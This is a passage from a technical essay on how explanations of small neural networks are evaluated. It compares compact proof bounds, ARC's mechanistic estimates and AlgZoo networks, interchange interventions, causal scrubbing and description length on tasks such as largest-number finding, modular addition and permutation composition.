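Gross and colleagues recover some of the loss with what they call the mean+diff trick. Suppose there are two wrong answers, A and B. The head puts the right answer 12 points ahead of A and 2 ahead of B. The direct path changes these leads by about −6 and +4 respectively, give or take 1 depending on the last number, so the real lead is always at least 5. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives 2 − 7 = −5, and the input is counted as wrong. The trick is to add the average direct path to the head's contribution first, which gives a lead of 6 over both wrong answers, and then subtract the worst deviation of 1, which gives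 the correct minimum of 5.

The trick is valid for any network, but it helps only if the part being averaged varies little. When it does, this true claim about the network leads to a higher guarantee.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2<sup>47</sup> | 2<sup>30</sup> |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2<sup>25</sup> | 2<sup>14</sup> |
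| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2<sup>21</sup> | 2<sup>13</sup> |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2<sup>21</sup> | 2<sup>13</sup> |
| Sub-cubic, attention reduced to its main directions | 0.675 | 2<sup>22</sup> | 2<sup>12</sup> |
| Same, with a cheaper limit on what the reduction leaves out | 0.316 | 2<sup>21</sup> | 2<sup>12</sup> |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks. The cubic proof needs about four million times less compute than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof needs 16 times less compute than the cubic proof, but its guaranteed accuracy is another 25 points lower. At this size, the saving doesn't seem worth the lower guarantee, though the saving would grow with the vocabulary.

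The operation counts are estimates, and the brute-force one seems high. It comes to 2<sup>23</sup> operations per sequence, but a network with 8,320 weights should need closer to 2<sup>16</sup>. Even with this corrected, brute force would need far more operations than the others.

Brute force's disadvantage also grows quickly with the length of the sequence. For sequences of 20 numbers, it would take about 2<sup>148</sup> operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2<sup>70</sup> times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes at that length. It guaranteed an average accuracy of 94.1% for sequences of 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20.

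The last two rows of the table make it hard to treat the guarantee as a grade for the explanation. Both proofs describe the attention as a few main directions plus a small remainder. They differ in how they bound the remainder, and this alone cuts the guarantee by more than half. A fair comparison of two explanations would need equally good proof techniques for both, which is hard to arrange when each explanation needs its own proof.

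Not every true detail raises the score. For example, attention rises almost linearly with the size of a number, but Gross and colleagues note that their proofs don't require noticing this.

### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column of the table gives the unexplained dimensionality, which measures how much a proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. Gross and colleagues calculate it by treating every component whose internal structure the proof doesn't use as an arbitrary lookup table and counting the entries.

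Brute force treats the whole network as one table, with 64 output scores for each of 64<sup>4</sup> sequences, or 64<sup>5</sup> = 2<sup>30</sup> entries in total. The cubic proof uses three 64-by-64 tables, for attention, copying and the direct path, and two 4-by-64 tables for positions. These add up to 12,800 entries, or about 2<sup>14</sup>.

This is more than the network's 8,320 weights, so simply listing the weights would seem to leave less to explain. The measure is better understood as how much someone has to check by enumeration, and it is useful mainly for comparing proofs about the same network.

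The count also doesn't test whether the explanation's structure is correct. A researcher who wrongly assumed that attention depended on one direction would get the same low count as one who was right. The mistake would show up in the guaranteed accuracy, so the count can't replace that measure.

### Errors that compound

The network's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the main directions from each matrix, the remainder looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, the remainder could change the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. Each step up in a number's size adds about 7 to its score, so the remainder is too small to change which number scores higher.

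To find the figure of 1.85, however, they had to multiply the matrices out, which is the work that a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. They tried several cheaper ways to limit the remainder:

| Method | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest by the differences within each row | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest stretching factors (singular values) of the four matrices | about 43 |
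| Bound the row differences one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 |

With a limit of 97, we can be sure that the larger of two numbers gets more attention only if they differ by at least 14. A limit of 2,732 is useless, because raising a number from 0 to 63 adds only about 440. When Gross and colleagues replaced the method that gives a limit of 5.67 with the one that gives 97, and kept the rest of the proof the same, the guarantee for this network fell from 0.635 to 0.293.

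The limits grow so fast because errors don't cancel in the worst case. Suppose a component adds up 100 small errors of size 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They typically come to about 0.1, but in the worst case they all have the same sign and come to 1. If four such stages multiply together, the worst case is 10,000 times the typical one. The best guarantee from a short proof can therefore be close to zero, even for a network that works almost perfectly. Gross and colleagues call this build-up of errors "compounding structureless noise" and regard it as a major obstacle to short proofs.

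They generally interpret a weak bound as a sign that something in the network remains unexplained. But they also suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise cancels. If they are right, even a complete explanation would give a weak bound, and the criterion would penalise it.

### A proof about an MLP

The largest-number networks have no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to the MLP in networks that add modulo 59 with constant attention. Zhong and colleagues had associated this design with the Pizza algorithm and had run its MLP on every input to confirm that it doubles an angle, which amounts to a brute-force proof.

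Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, with its own starting angle φ, and that its effect on the output is shifted by almost exactly twice that angle. Adding up such neurons approximates an integral:

```
∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ  =  (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c))
   (φ from −π to π)
```

The right-hand side is proportional to the Clock's score for candidate c. Averaging the two inputs before the MLP multiplies this score by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which gives the Pizza's score. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, and its weights determine the rectangle's width.

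This turns the MLP's error into a numerical integration problem. The relevant curve is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's angle, it differs from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. Yip and colleagues add up these differences, plus a term for neurons whose output angle isn't exactly double. The sum depends on the neurons' angles and widths but not on a, b or c, so one calculation covers every input. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas brute force runs every neuron on all 3,481 input pairs.

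| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved upper limit | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The proved limits are more than ten times the actual errors, again because of cancellation. The rectangles overshoot the curve in some places and undershoot it in others, and Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this without a lot of computation.

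They call a limit below 1 non-vacuous, which is a lenient standard. When they repeated the analysis on more networks, even a naive limit on the integration error met it, at 0.85, while their own limit had a median of 0.40. That median covers only the cases where the actual errors were small, which were 82% of those tested. The cases came from 100 of 151 networks, chosen because every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. The limits also apply to the MLP's error at one frequency at a time, so they don't guarantee that the network gets any particular share of its sums right.

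Another gap is that the proof covers only the neurons' main frequencies, while most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This weaker response helps when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza's score is zero. Because of it, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the network's output scores and the Pizza formula only 86%. For the part of the MLP's response that performs the integration, the Clock formula explained 85% and the Pizza formula 99%. A researcher who compared the two formulas only on the final outputs would have picked the Clock, even though the network's main mechanism is the Pizza's.

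### From guarantees to typical-case estimates

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might avoid compounding errors by asking what unexplained parts typically do instead of the worst they could do. They take this idea from Christiano, Neyman and Xu's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which presumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the 100 small errors above, this presumption gives an estimate of about 0.1 instead of 1. An explanation must then identify the connections that matter.

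ARC, which also proposed surprise accounting, has developed this into what it calls mechanistic estimates. A mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy comes from reasoning about its weights rather than testing it on examples. Unlike a proof bound, the estimate can be too high as well as too low, and nothing certifies it in advance, so researchers have to score it by how close it is to the network's actual accuracy.

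ARC compares it with random sampling at the same computing cost. This is a demanding comparison, because sampling works well on any network and requires no understanding. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 random inputs typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points. A compact proof would look weak by this standard. A thousand random sequences would reveal the accuracy of a largest-number network to within about 0.1 points, while the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 70%. (The sample gives no certainty, of course, which is what the proof is for.)

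ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports that ARC has reoriented its research around the goal of outperforming sampling. The underlying conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that for any computing budget, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling if given suitable advice about the network. An explanation would be one form of advice.

The clearest success so far is on networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of such a network. The method, a form of cumulant propagation, carries an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had already described the general algorithm, but new details made it accurate enough to beat sampling on wide networks.

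Random weights are a favourable case because the presumption of independence holds almost by construction. Training makes the weights depend on one another, and an explanation would have to describe those dependencies. One of ARC's ideas, also from *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, is to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could have been drawn at random. ARC regards this distribution as a compression of the weights, so this criterion may turn out to require a short description as well.

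### Networks too small to be this hard

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, on which researchers can try to meet these standards. The family that ARC has studied longest consists of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
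|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | Full, in ARC's view |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC measures success on these networks in two ways. The practical measure is the comparison with sampling, scored by squared error. The stricter measure is surprise accounting, which compares total surprise with the bits of optimisation that went into the network.

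The smallest network has to pick the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. The difference between its two output scores is a weighted difference of the inputs, with weights that change between six regions of the input plane. In four of the regions, the answer is always right as long as the correct input has the larger weight. In the other two, the weights have to be nearly equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048. ARC used this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as accurate.

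| What ARC had to check | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which weight is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That the weights nearly match in two regions | about 22 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC judges 40 bits to be a plausible match for the optimisation that produced the network, but has not measured this. The explanation is also close to brute force, since it goes through the six regions one at a time. ARC accepts that here because there are so few. In a deeper network, the number of regions grows exponentially, and checking them all would take more bits than the weights contain.

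For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that this explanation is complete.

Neither approach is enough for the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for meaningful neurons. Two of the network's 16 hidden neurons always add up to the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative). One holds the previous maximum, and the other holds the amount, if any, by which the newest number exceeds it. On the sequence 3, 1, 5, they go from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2). Three more neurons build on these two, and two of the three track the maximum with one of the numbers left out. This is useful for the task because when the largest number is left out, the maximum is the second-largest number.

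ARC then hand-designed a network that uses this idea for all ten positions and is 99% accurate. But it has 22 hidden neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are more densely connected, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis reaches more complex neurons.

The account of the first few neurons might well pass an interchange intervention, so a researcher using that criterion could report a successful partial explanation. ARC does not consider the network fully understood, because nobody there has used the account to produce an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would regard matching sampling on this network as a major breakthrough and has set it as a public challenge.

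ARC proposes averaging a method's squared error over many copies of the network, each with enough random noise added to its weights to change the accuracy noticeably. A single good estimate wouldn't meet the challenge, because someone who guessed 95% without looking at the network would be off by only 0.3 points.

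## Comparing the verdicts

ARC's partial account of its 432-parameter network might look successful under an interchange intervention, but it doesn't yet meet ARC's own standard. Researchers have to score the same explanations under all the criteria to find out how often they conflict like this, and which criteria to trust when they do.

### Choosing the explanations

The pool should contain the true explanation and several false ones with different faults. In the compiled `frac_prevs` network, MLP 1 marks the x's and the head in attention layer 2 averages the marks. Because the weights are known, we can work out how each explanation would score:

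| Explanation | Circuit faithfulness | IIA | Length | Proof bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: MLP 1 marks, the head averages | High | High | Medium | High |
| Incomplete: names only the head | Low | High | Short | Low |
| Padded: adds the idle MLP 2 | High | High | Long | High |
| Misplaced: attention layer 1 marks, the head averages | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Wrong algorithm: the head counts the x's, MLP 2 divides by position | High | Low | Long | Low |

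These verdicts are predictions, not measurements. They assume resample ablation and a proof that relies on every claim in the explanation. Length counts only the explanation, not corrections for its mistakes.

The incomplete explanation passes IIA because its one claim, about the head's output, is true. The wrong algorithm gives correct answers, and its circuit contains everything the network uses, so circuit faithfulness can't rule it out. Swapping the output of MLP 2 shows that it is wrong, because MLP 2 writes nothing and the swap has no effect. The true explanation is not the sole top scorer in any of the four columns.

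A full comparison would go as follows:

1. Before scoring, fix the inputs, the replacement values, the language in which to measure length, and the proof technique. Each of these can change the ranking.
2. Write down the true explanation with its correct rewordings, and at least one explanation with each fault.
3. Score every explanation under every criterion, and estimate how much each score varies from sample to sample.
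4. For each pair of explanations, record which one each criterion prefers. Treat differences smaller than the noise as ties.
5. Count how often two criteria prefer opposite explanations, and how often each criterion prefers a false explanation to the true one.

### What counts as disagreement

The criteria give results as bits, percentages or guarantees, so only their rankings of explanations are comparable. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. A tie under either criterion doesn't count.

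Feature attributions and rationales explain a single decision by the parts of the input that mattered, not by the model's circuits. One criterion for judging them, sufficiency, tests whether the selected words are enough to support the model's prediction. Another, comprehensiveness, tests whether deleting those words weakens the prediction.

For example, suppose a model gives a film review a 0.5 probability of being negative, adds 0.3 if the review contains "dull" or "boring", and adds 0.15 if it contains "overlong". A review with all three words gets 0.95. Keeping only "dull" gives 0.8 and keeping only "overlong" gives 0.65, so "dull" is the better explanation by sufficiency. But deleting "dull" changes nothing, because "boring" is still there, while deleting "overlong" lowers the probability to 0.8, so "overlong" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness.

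The definition also applies to circuits. In the `frac_prevs` table, circuit faithfulness and length rank 5 of the 10 pairs of explanations in opposite orders. Circuit faithfulness and IIA are both causal criteria, but they reverse one pair, the incomplete explanation and the wrong algorithm. Circuit faithfulness and the proof bound reverse no pairs. One reversed pair is enough to meet the definition, so the share of reversed pairs is more informative than a yes or no.

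Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves several choices open and each criterion settles them differently, so the criteria measure different quantities, not one quantity with different errors. The right criterion then depends on what the explanation is for. That seems correct for a bank that has to give reasons for refusing a loan. When the purpose is to identify the mechanism, and the mechanism is known, we can also ask which criterion ranks the true explanation higher.

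### A unit with twenty small inputs

A small constructed example shows how far apart the verdicts can be without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a network's output unit computes

```
output = sign( 1.15·x1 + 0.1·(x2 + x3 + ... + x21) )
```

where every input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the task is to report the sign of x1. The unit gets this wrong only when at least 16 of the 20 small inputs oppose x1. With 16 against and 4 in favour, they contribute 1.2 in the wrong direction, which just outweighs 1.15. This happens for 6,196 of the 1,048,576 combinations of small inputs, so "it reads x1" matches the unit on 99.4% of inputs. It is also the shortest explanation that comes close.

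Pessimal ablation, however, certifies 0% accuracy for an explanation that leaves out all 20 small inputs, because the proof has to assume that they all oppose x1, which would make the unit always wrong. A better guarantee requires tracking some of them. If the explanation tracks ten, the proof counts the other ten as opposing x1, so it can certify an answer only when at most five of the tracked ones also oppose x1, which is true for 62.3% of inputs.

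The table adds two scores from ordinary mean ablation, which sets the untracked inputs to their average of zero.

| Small inputs tracked | Agreement with the unit | Accuracy on the task | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 100% | 62.3% |
| 15 | 99.4% | 99.95% | 94.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

If we judge the ablated unit by its accuracy on the task, the shortest explanation ranks above the complete one, because the small inputs only reduce accuracy. The complete explanation ranks higher by the proof bound and by agreement with the intact unit, though the difference in agreement is so small that a modest sample could miss it.

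Compression can favor either explanation, depending on the number of answers. Correcting the errors of "it reads x1" takes about 0.05 bits per answer. If naming the 20 small inputs takes 5 bits each, the complete explanation gives a shorter total description after about 1,900 answers.

The explanation is right 99.4% of the time but gets 0% because it leaves out the other 20 inputs. Someone who knew only that the unit reads x1 couldn't rule out that those inputs always oppose it. The complete explanation also makes the proof shorter. All the small inputs have the same weight, so only the number that oppose x1 matters, which leaves 21 cases to check instead of over a million.

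### Conflicts between causal tests

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can also rank two explanations in opposite orders, because they use an explanation differently. Causal scrubbing swaps activations that should be interchangeable according to the explanation, then checks whether performance is preserved. An interchange intervention uses the explanation to predict a new output, while the parts of the network outside the mapping still run on the original input.

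One example is a network that adds 1 to a binary number and outputs "copied bit XOR carry" at each position. Explanation A has the right locations for the copied bit and the carry, but the wrong rule for combining them (AND instead of XOR). Explanation B has the right rule and the right location for the carry, but no location for the copied bit.

Causal scrubbing accepts A. It replaces the copied bit with one of the same value from another input and does the same for the carry. The network still combines them with XOR, so its answers stay correct and the false claim about AND is never tested. Causal scrubbing rejects B because it fills the component that holds the copied bit with activations from random inputs.

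Interchange interventions give the opposite ranking. Swapping the carry changes the output exactly as B predicts, since the copied bit stays in place. A fails whenever AND and XOR give different answers. So a high score from causal scrubbing is better evidence that nothing important is missing, and a high IIA is better evidence for the rule that connects the variables. (If A assigned its AND result to a component inside the network, causal scrubbing could catch it as well.)

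### Agreement and disagreement in the largest-number networks

Measurements on the largest-number networks show how the criteria relate. Gross and colleagues' explanation, in which a single direction determines the attention scores, is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others. They measured its accuracy by dividing the strength of that direction by the strength of the next one. This ratio averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130.

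Among proofs of the same type and length, networks with a higher ratio tended to get higher guarantees. The trend was clearest for one strategy:

```
guaranteed accuracy / actual accuracy = 0.44 + 0.00020 · ratio      (R² = 0.41)
```

The ratio therefore accounts for 41% of the variation in this strategy's results, but the effect is small. A network whose ratio is one standard deviation above average gains only about 2.6 percentage points.

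This supports the idea that true explanations yield better proof bounds, but not very strongly. The explanation stayed the same while the networks varied, so the result doesn't compare rival explanations. The connection also follows partly from how the bound is calculated. The proof must allow for the worst case in whatever the main direction leaves out, so a larger remainder directly lowers the guarantee.

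Across their 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues also found that proofs requiring less compute tended to have lower unexplained dimensionality, a correlation they call "suggestive". In the averages they report, the low-compute proofs differ from one another by only about a factor of two on either measure, so the pattern depends mainly on the contrast with the cubic proof and brute force.

The disagreement is between ablations and low-compute proofs. By ablation, the effect of position on attention is negligible (accuracy stays at 0.9993), and the direct path from the last number to the output looks equally unimportant. The direct path's entries are typically about 2.5 in size, while the head's copying favours the right answer by about 22 points. Yet the low-compute proofs that use these simplifications still lose at least 30 percentage points.

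For the direct path, the loss can be almost total. In one strategy, Gross and colleagues approximated the path by its main direction and bounded the rest using only singular values. The guarantee fell to 0.0000034, or about 57 of the nearly 17 million sequences. A better bound on the rest raised it to 0.633. Both proofs used the same networks and the same claim about the direct path, so most of the loss came from the proof technique, not from a fault in the explanation.

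### Rival accounts of group operations

The most informative comparison so far is between the contradictory explanations from Chughtai's and Stander's teams. Their networks learned to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a row of objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the one that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Modular addition is the same type of task, because it also combines two members of a mathematical group.

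#### Matrices or positions

According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. It then gives the highest score to the candidate whose matrix matches the product. The Clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices rotate a circle.

This account did well on ablations. In the main network, two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Keeping only that part cut the loss by 70%. Removing the larger of the two matrix products from the MLP raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than the loss of about 4.8 from guessing at random among 120 answers.

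In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues used the same design and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from one trivial case where the matrices are +1 and −1. They concluded that most neurons track where a particular card ends up. For instance, all the rearrangements that put card 1 in place 5 form a set called a coset.

One of the examples can be described with five cards that are rearranged twice. Places 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. A neuron for "card 1 ends in place 5" takes the value of the place from which the second rearrangement fills place 5, and subtracts the value of the place to which the first rearrangement moves card 1. If both are place 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0, and card 1 does end in place 5. If card 1 moves to place 2 but the second rearrangement fills place 5 from place 1, the result is 4 − 2 = 2, so the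 neuron is active and counts against every answer with card 1 in place 5. Negative results become zero, so other neurons have to supply the information lost there.

Ablations also supported this account. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit it left accuracy unchanged, and the other two still scored 98% and 99%. Stander and colleagues also showed that their account predicts the match the earlier team had found between output scores and matrices. Candidates that share more cosets with the right answer get higher scores, and the number of shared cosets correlates with the matrix formula. Most of the evidence for the matrices therefore fits both accounts.

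#### A third account

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied how the neurons work together. They found that the neurons have both of the properties the earlier teams had described, as well as additional structure. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov.) In the simplest case, there is a neuron for each of the 25 combinations of card and place. All 25 neurons use the same five place values and affect the output equally strongly.

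This addition explains why the network gets the right answer. No active neuron counts against any placement in the right candidate. For a wrong candidate, the five differences between place values add up to zero but aren't all zero, so at least one is positive, and its neuron counts against that candidate.

The extra structure also explains a puzzle from *A Toy Model of Universality*. Two sets of matrices have the same size, but networks learn one much more often. Wu and colleagues point out that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common set and at least 100 for the rarer one. The earlier account gave no reason to expect a difference.

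#### What the proofs found

To score an explanation, Wu and colleagues use it to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. They then compare this network with the real one:

```
certified accuracy = share of input pairs for which
    lead of the right answer in the idealised network
      > most that the difference between the networks could take away
```

Under their own account, changing the inputs only changes which neuron does which part of the work. The right answer therefore has the same lead for all 14,400 pairs, and running the idealised network once is enough to find it. They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects:

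| Basis of the guarantee | Average certified accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Wu's account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Wu's account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | not reported |

The proof based on their own account certified at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The averages also imply a guarantee of almost zero for the 45 networks that didn't fit. In some, the place values varied between neurons, and in others, some combinations were missing. These are real departures from the explanation, so the low scores were justified. However, the proof program checks for the structure the explanation describes before calculating anything, so it would presumably have given such networks no credit anyway.

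The coset account scored 0% because it doesn't specify the place values or the exact effect of each neuron on the output, and it doesn't mention the bias, a constant that the network adds to each output score. Wu and colleagues also trained networks without a bias to give the account a better chance, but it still scored 0%. The right answer did lead in the idealised network, but the possible error was much larger than its lead.

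They report that they couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either. It treats the multiplication in the MLP as a black box, so a proof based on it would probably have to use brute force, running that step on every pair.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a zero is weak evidence against the coset account. They had to translate an informal explanation into a proof, and they may have done so more pessimistically than necessary. They also had more reason to polish the proof for their own account. In the terms of the `frac_prevs` table, both earlier accounts look more incomplete than false. Wu and colleagues show that a neuron's response to one input has the structure they describe exactly when it has both properties the earlier teams found.

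#### What the interventions missed

Stander and colleagues became confident in the coset account only after a series of interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group has no cosets that a network could use, so the coset account must be false for these networks.

| Intervention | Accuracy, five cards | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
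|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with mean +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |
| Make negative activations positive instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |

Every result has the same direction in both columns. The last intervention lowered the loss in both, which Stander and colleagues had listed among the things the matrix account couldn't explain. Wu and colleagues give a more general reason. An activation function that sets negative numbers to zero returns half its input plus half the input's absolute value. In these networks, the half-input terms cancel when the neurons are added up. Using absolute values instead therefore roughly doubles the activations, which makes a network that is already right more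 confident.

These interventions apply the causal criterion only weakly. Each alters the network wholesale, and the coset account predicts only whether performance should fall. A sharper test would change the place value that one neuron receives and check a prediction about which answers lose points. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust success on interventions that any working network would pass, but it doesn't show that the coset account would have passed a well-chosen set of interchange interventions.

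Wu and colleagues also object that interventions don't measure how much an explanation compresses a network. They didn't calculate description lengths, but a rough count is possible for a minimal 25-neuron circuit. For each neuron, the coset account leaves free five values per input and up to 120 effects on the output, which comes to about 3,250 numbers in all. Wu's account leaves about five, four to set the place values and one for the overall strength. A measure that counted these numbers would probably rank the two accounts in the same order as the proofs did, even though Wu's takes longer to state in words.

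### How construction favours a criterion

The permutation networks learned through ordinary training, but most networks with known mechanisms come from a procedure that suits some explanation criteria better than others.

| Source of the network | Criteria it is likely to favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled with Tracr | Description length, proof bounds | Most weights are zero, and a short program describes the rest |
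| Planted with Strict IIT | IIA, resample ablation | Training rewards the network for passing swap tests |
| Reverse-engineered | Whichever criteria the researchers relied on | The accepted explanation had to pass them |

The effect is clearest for planted circuits. Gupta and colleagues trained their main networks until the true explanation had an IIA of 100%, so that score is no evidence for the criterion. IIA can still fail on these networks by giving a false explanation a high score too, so only false explanations can test it there. Resample ablation has the same advantage because it uses the same kind of swap.

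The idea that tests on compiled networks are biased towards compression is an inference from how Tracr works. Most of the weights in a compiled network are zero, so a true explanation can account for the weights in very few bits. In a trained network, the same explanation would leave thousands of small irregular weights to describe. A test on compiled networks could therefore make description length look more reliable than it is.

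Proofs benefit for a similar reason. When a position in a Tracr network has selected something, at most about 2 parts in 10<sup>22</sup> of its attention goes elsewhere, so pessimal ablation can change very little. In the largest-number networks, small errors accumulate and ruin the proofs that take little compute.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to test each criterion on networks whose construction doesn't favour it, such as description length on planted circuits and IIA on compiled ones. Picking out the true explanation in these networks is stronger evidence for a criterion than succeeding only in networks that favour it.

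### Scoring one pool under every criterion

Existing benchmarks mostly compare methods for finding explanations, and take the criterion as given. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One track compares ways of finding circuits, and the other compares ways of locating a variable in the activations. On the second track, distributed alignment search did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

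*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a circuit track in which entrants submit circuits of several sizes and are scored on the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. This score rewards methods that find small circuits that are still faithful, so it combines a causal criterion with a crude form of compression. It can also hide cases where one method is better at small sizes and another at large ones.

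The variable track's evaluation changes a variable in the transformed activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports substantial improvements from entries that used nonlinear functions in training. But Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear maps can reach a perfect IIA even on untrained models, so some of the gain might come from the maps rather than from better explanations. The organisers could use a model with a planted mechanism to check whether the highest-scoring entries also find the right location.

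None of the studies covered so far scores one pool of explanations under all three families of criteria. Wu and colleagues come closest. They evaluated the coset account with both interventions and proofs, but on different sets of networks, and they didn't measure length.

The three networks that Shaw and colleagues compiled from parity programs would be a good place to start. Each has one true program and two false ones that give the same answers. A researcher could add incomplete, padded and misplaced versions of each program, then score them all by IIA, description length and proof bound. Planting the same three algorithms with Strict IIT would give a second set of networks with a different bias. If a criterion ranked the true program first in only one set, the likely reason would be how the networks were built.

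## Judging what carries over to larger models

Even if a criterion picked out the true program in every one of those parity networks, the result would only cover small networks that run one algorithm each. People want to use these criteria on language models with billions of parameters, where nobody can look up the true mechanism. How well a result from small networks applies to a large model depends on whether the criterion passed or failed, and why.

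### What a failure shows

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their planted networks will also fail on large models. This worst-case argument depends on small networks being easier in every way that affects the method. They usually are, since they have fewer components and only one task, but there are exceptions.

One possible exception is the small gradients in Gupta and colleagues' networks. These may come from training to perfect scores, which nobody does with language models, and they may be why edge attribution patching, a gradient-based search method, did poorly. But Gupta and colleagues also call the poor result understandable because earlier work had criticised the method, and those criticisms may well apply to large models. One way to test whether small gradients caused the poor result would be to stop the planting before the scores are perfect, check that the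 gradients are larger, and run the method again.

Other methods are useful only on larger networks. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders because their networks have too few features for the results to mean much. In effect, they exempt one method from their own argument. Similarly, ARC's estimates for random networks beat sampling on wide networks but not on narrow ones.

A criterion can also look weak because a small task has few input pairs on which to test an explanation. The two-input logic gates each have only 16 pairs of base and source inputs, while a language task has millions of possible pairs.

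Before assuming a failure will also occur in larger models, it helps to know what caused it. Zero ablation gave wrong results for many planted circuits, apparently because components outside them supply constants. Components in language models also have nonzero averages, so the same error seems likely there. The failure of unrestricted alignment maps is supported by a proof, and Sutter's team observed it in untrained Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. The small-gradient problem, however, might disappear in a normally trained model.

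### What a pass shows

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a bad criterion can pass an easy test. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 candidate criteria would work on language models, so one chosen at random has a 20% chance of working.

| Test on small networks | Good criteria that pass | Bad criteria that pass | Chance of working after a fail | Chance of working after a pass |
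|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 5% | 31% |
| Easy, with quirks that fail some good criteria | 12 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 17% | 23% |
| With false explanations close to the true one | 18 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 3% | 64% |

In the first row, a fail is nearly decisive and a pass changes little. Gupta and colleagues rely on this asymmetry. With quirks, neither a pass nor a fail provides almost any evidence. False explanations that are hard to reject are worth including because, as the last row shows, they make a pass much more informative without requiring a larger network.

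### Equal accuracy, different circuit sizes

Another approach is to check a measuring procedure on networks small enough to tabulate completely, then apply the same procedure to larger ones. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint, did this for claims about the size of a circuit. They define two quantities:

```
μ_S = share of swaps of the set S after which the output follows the donor
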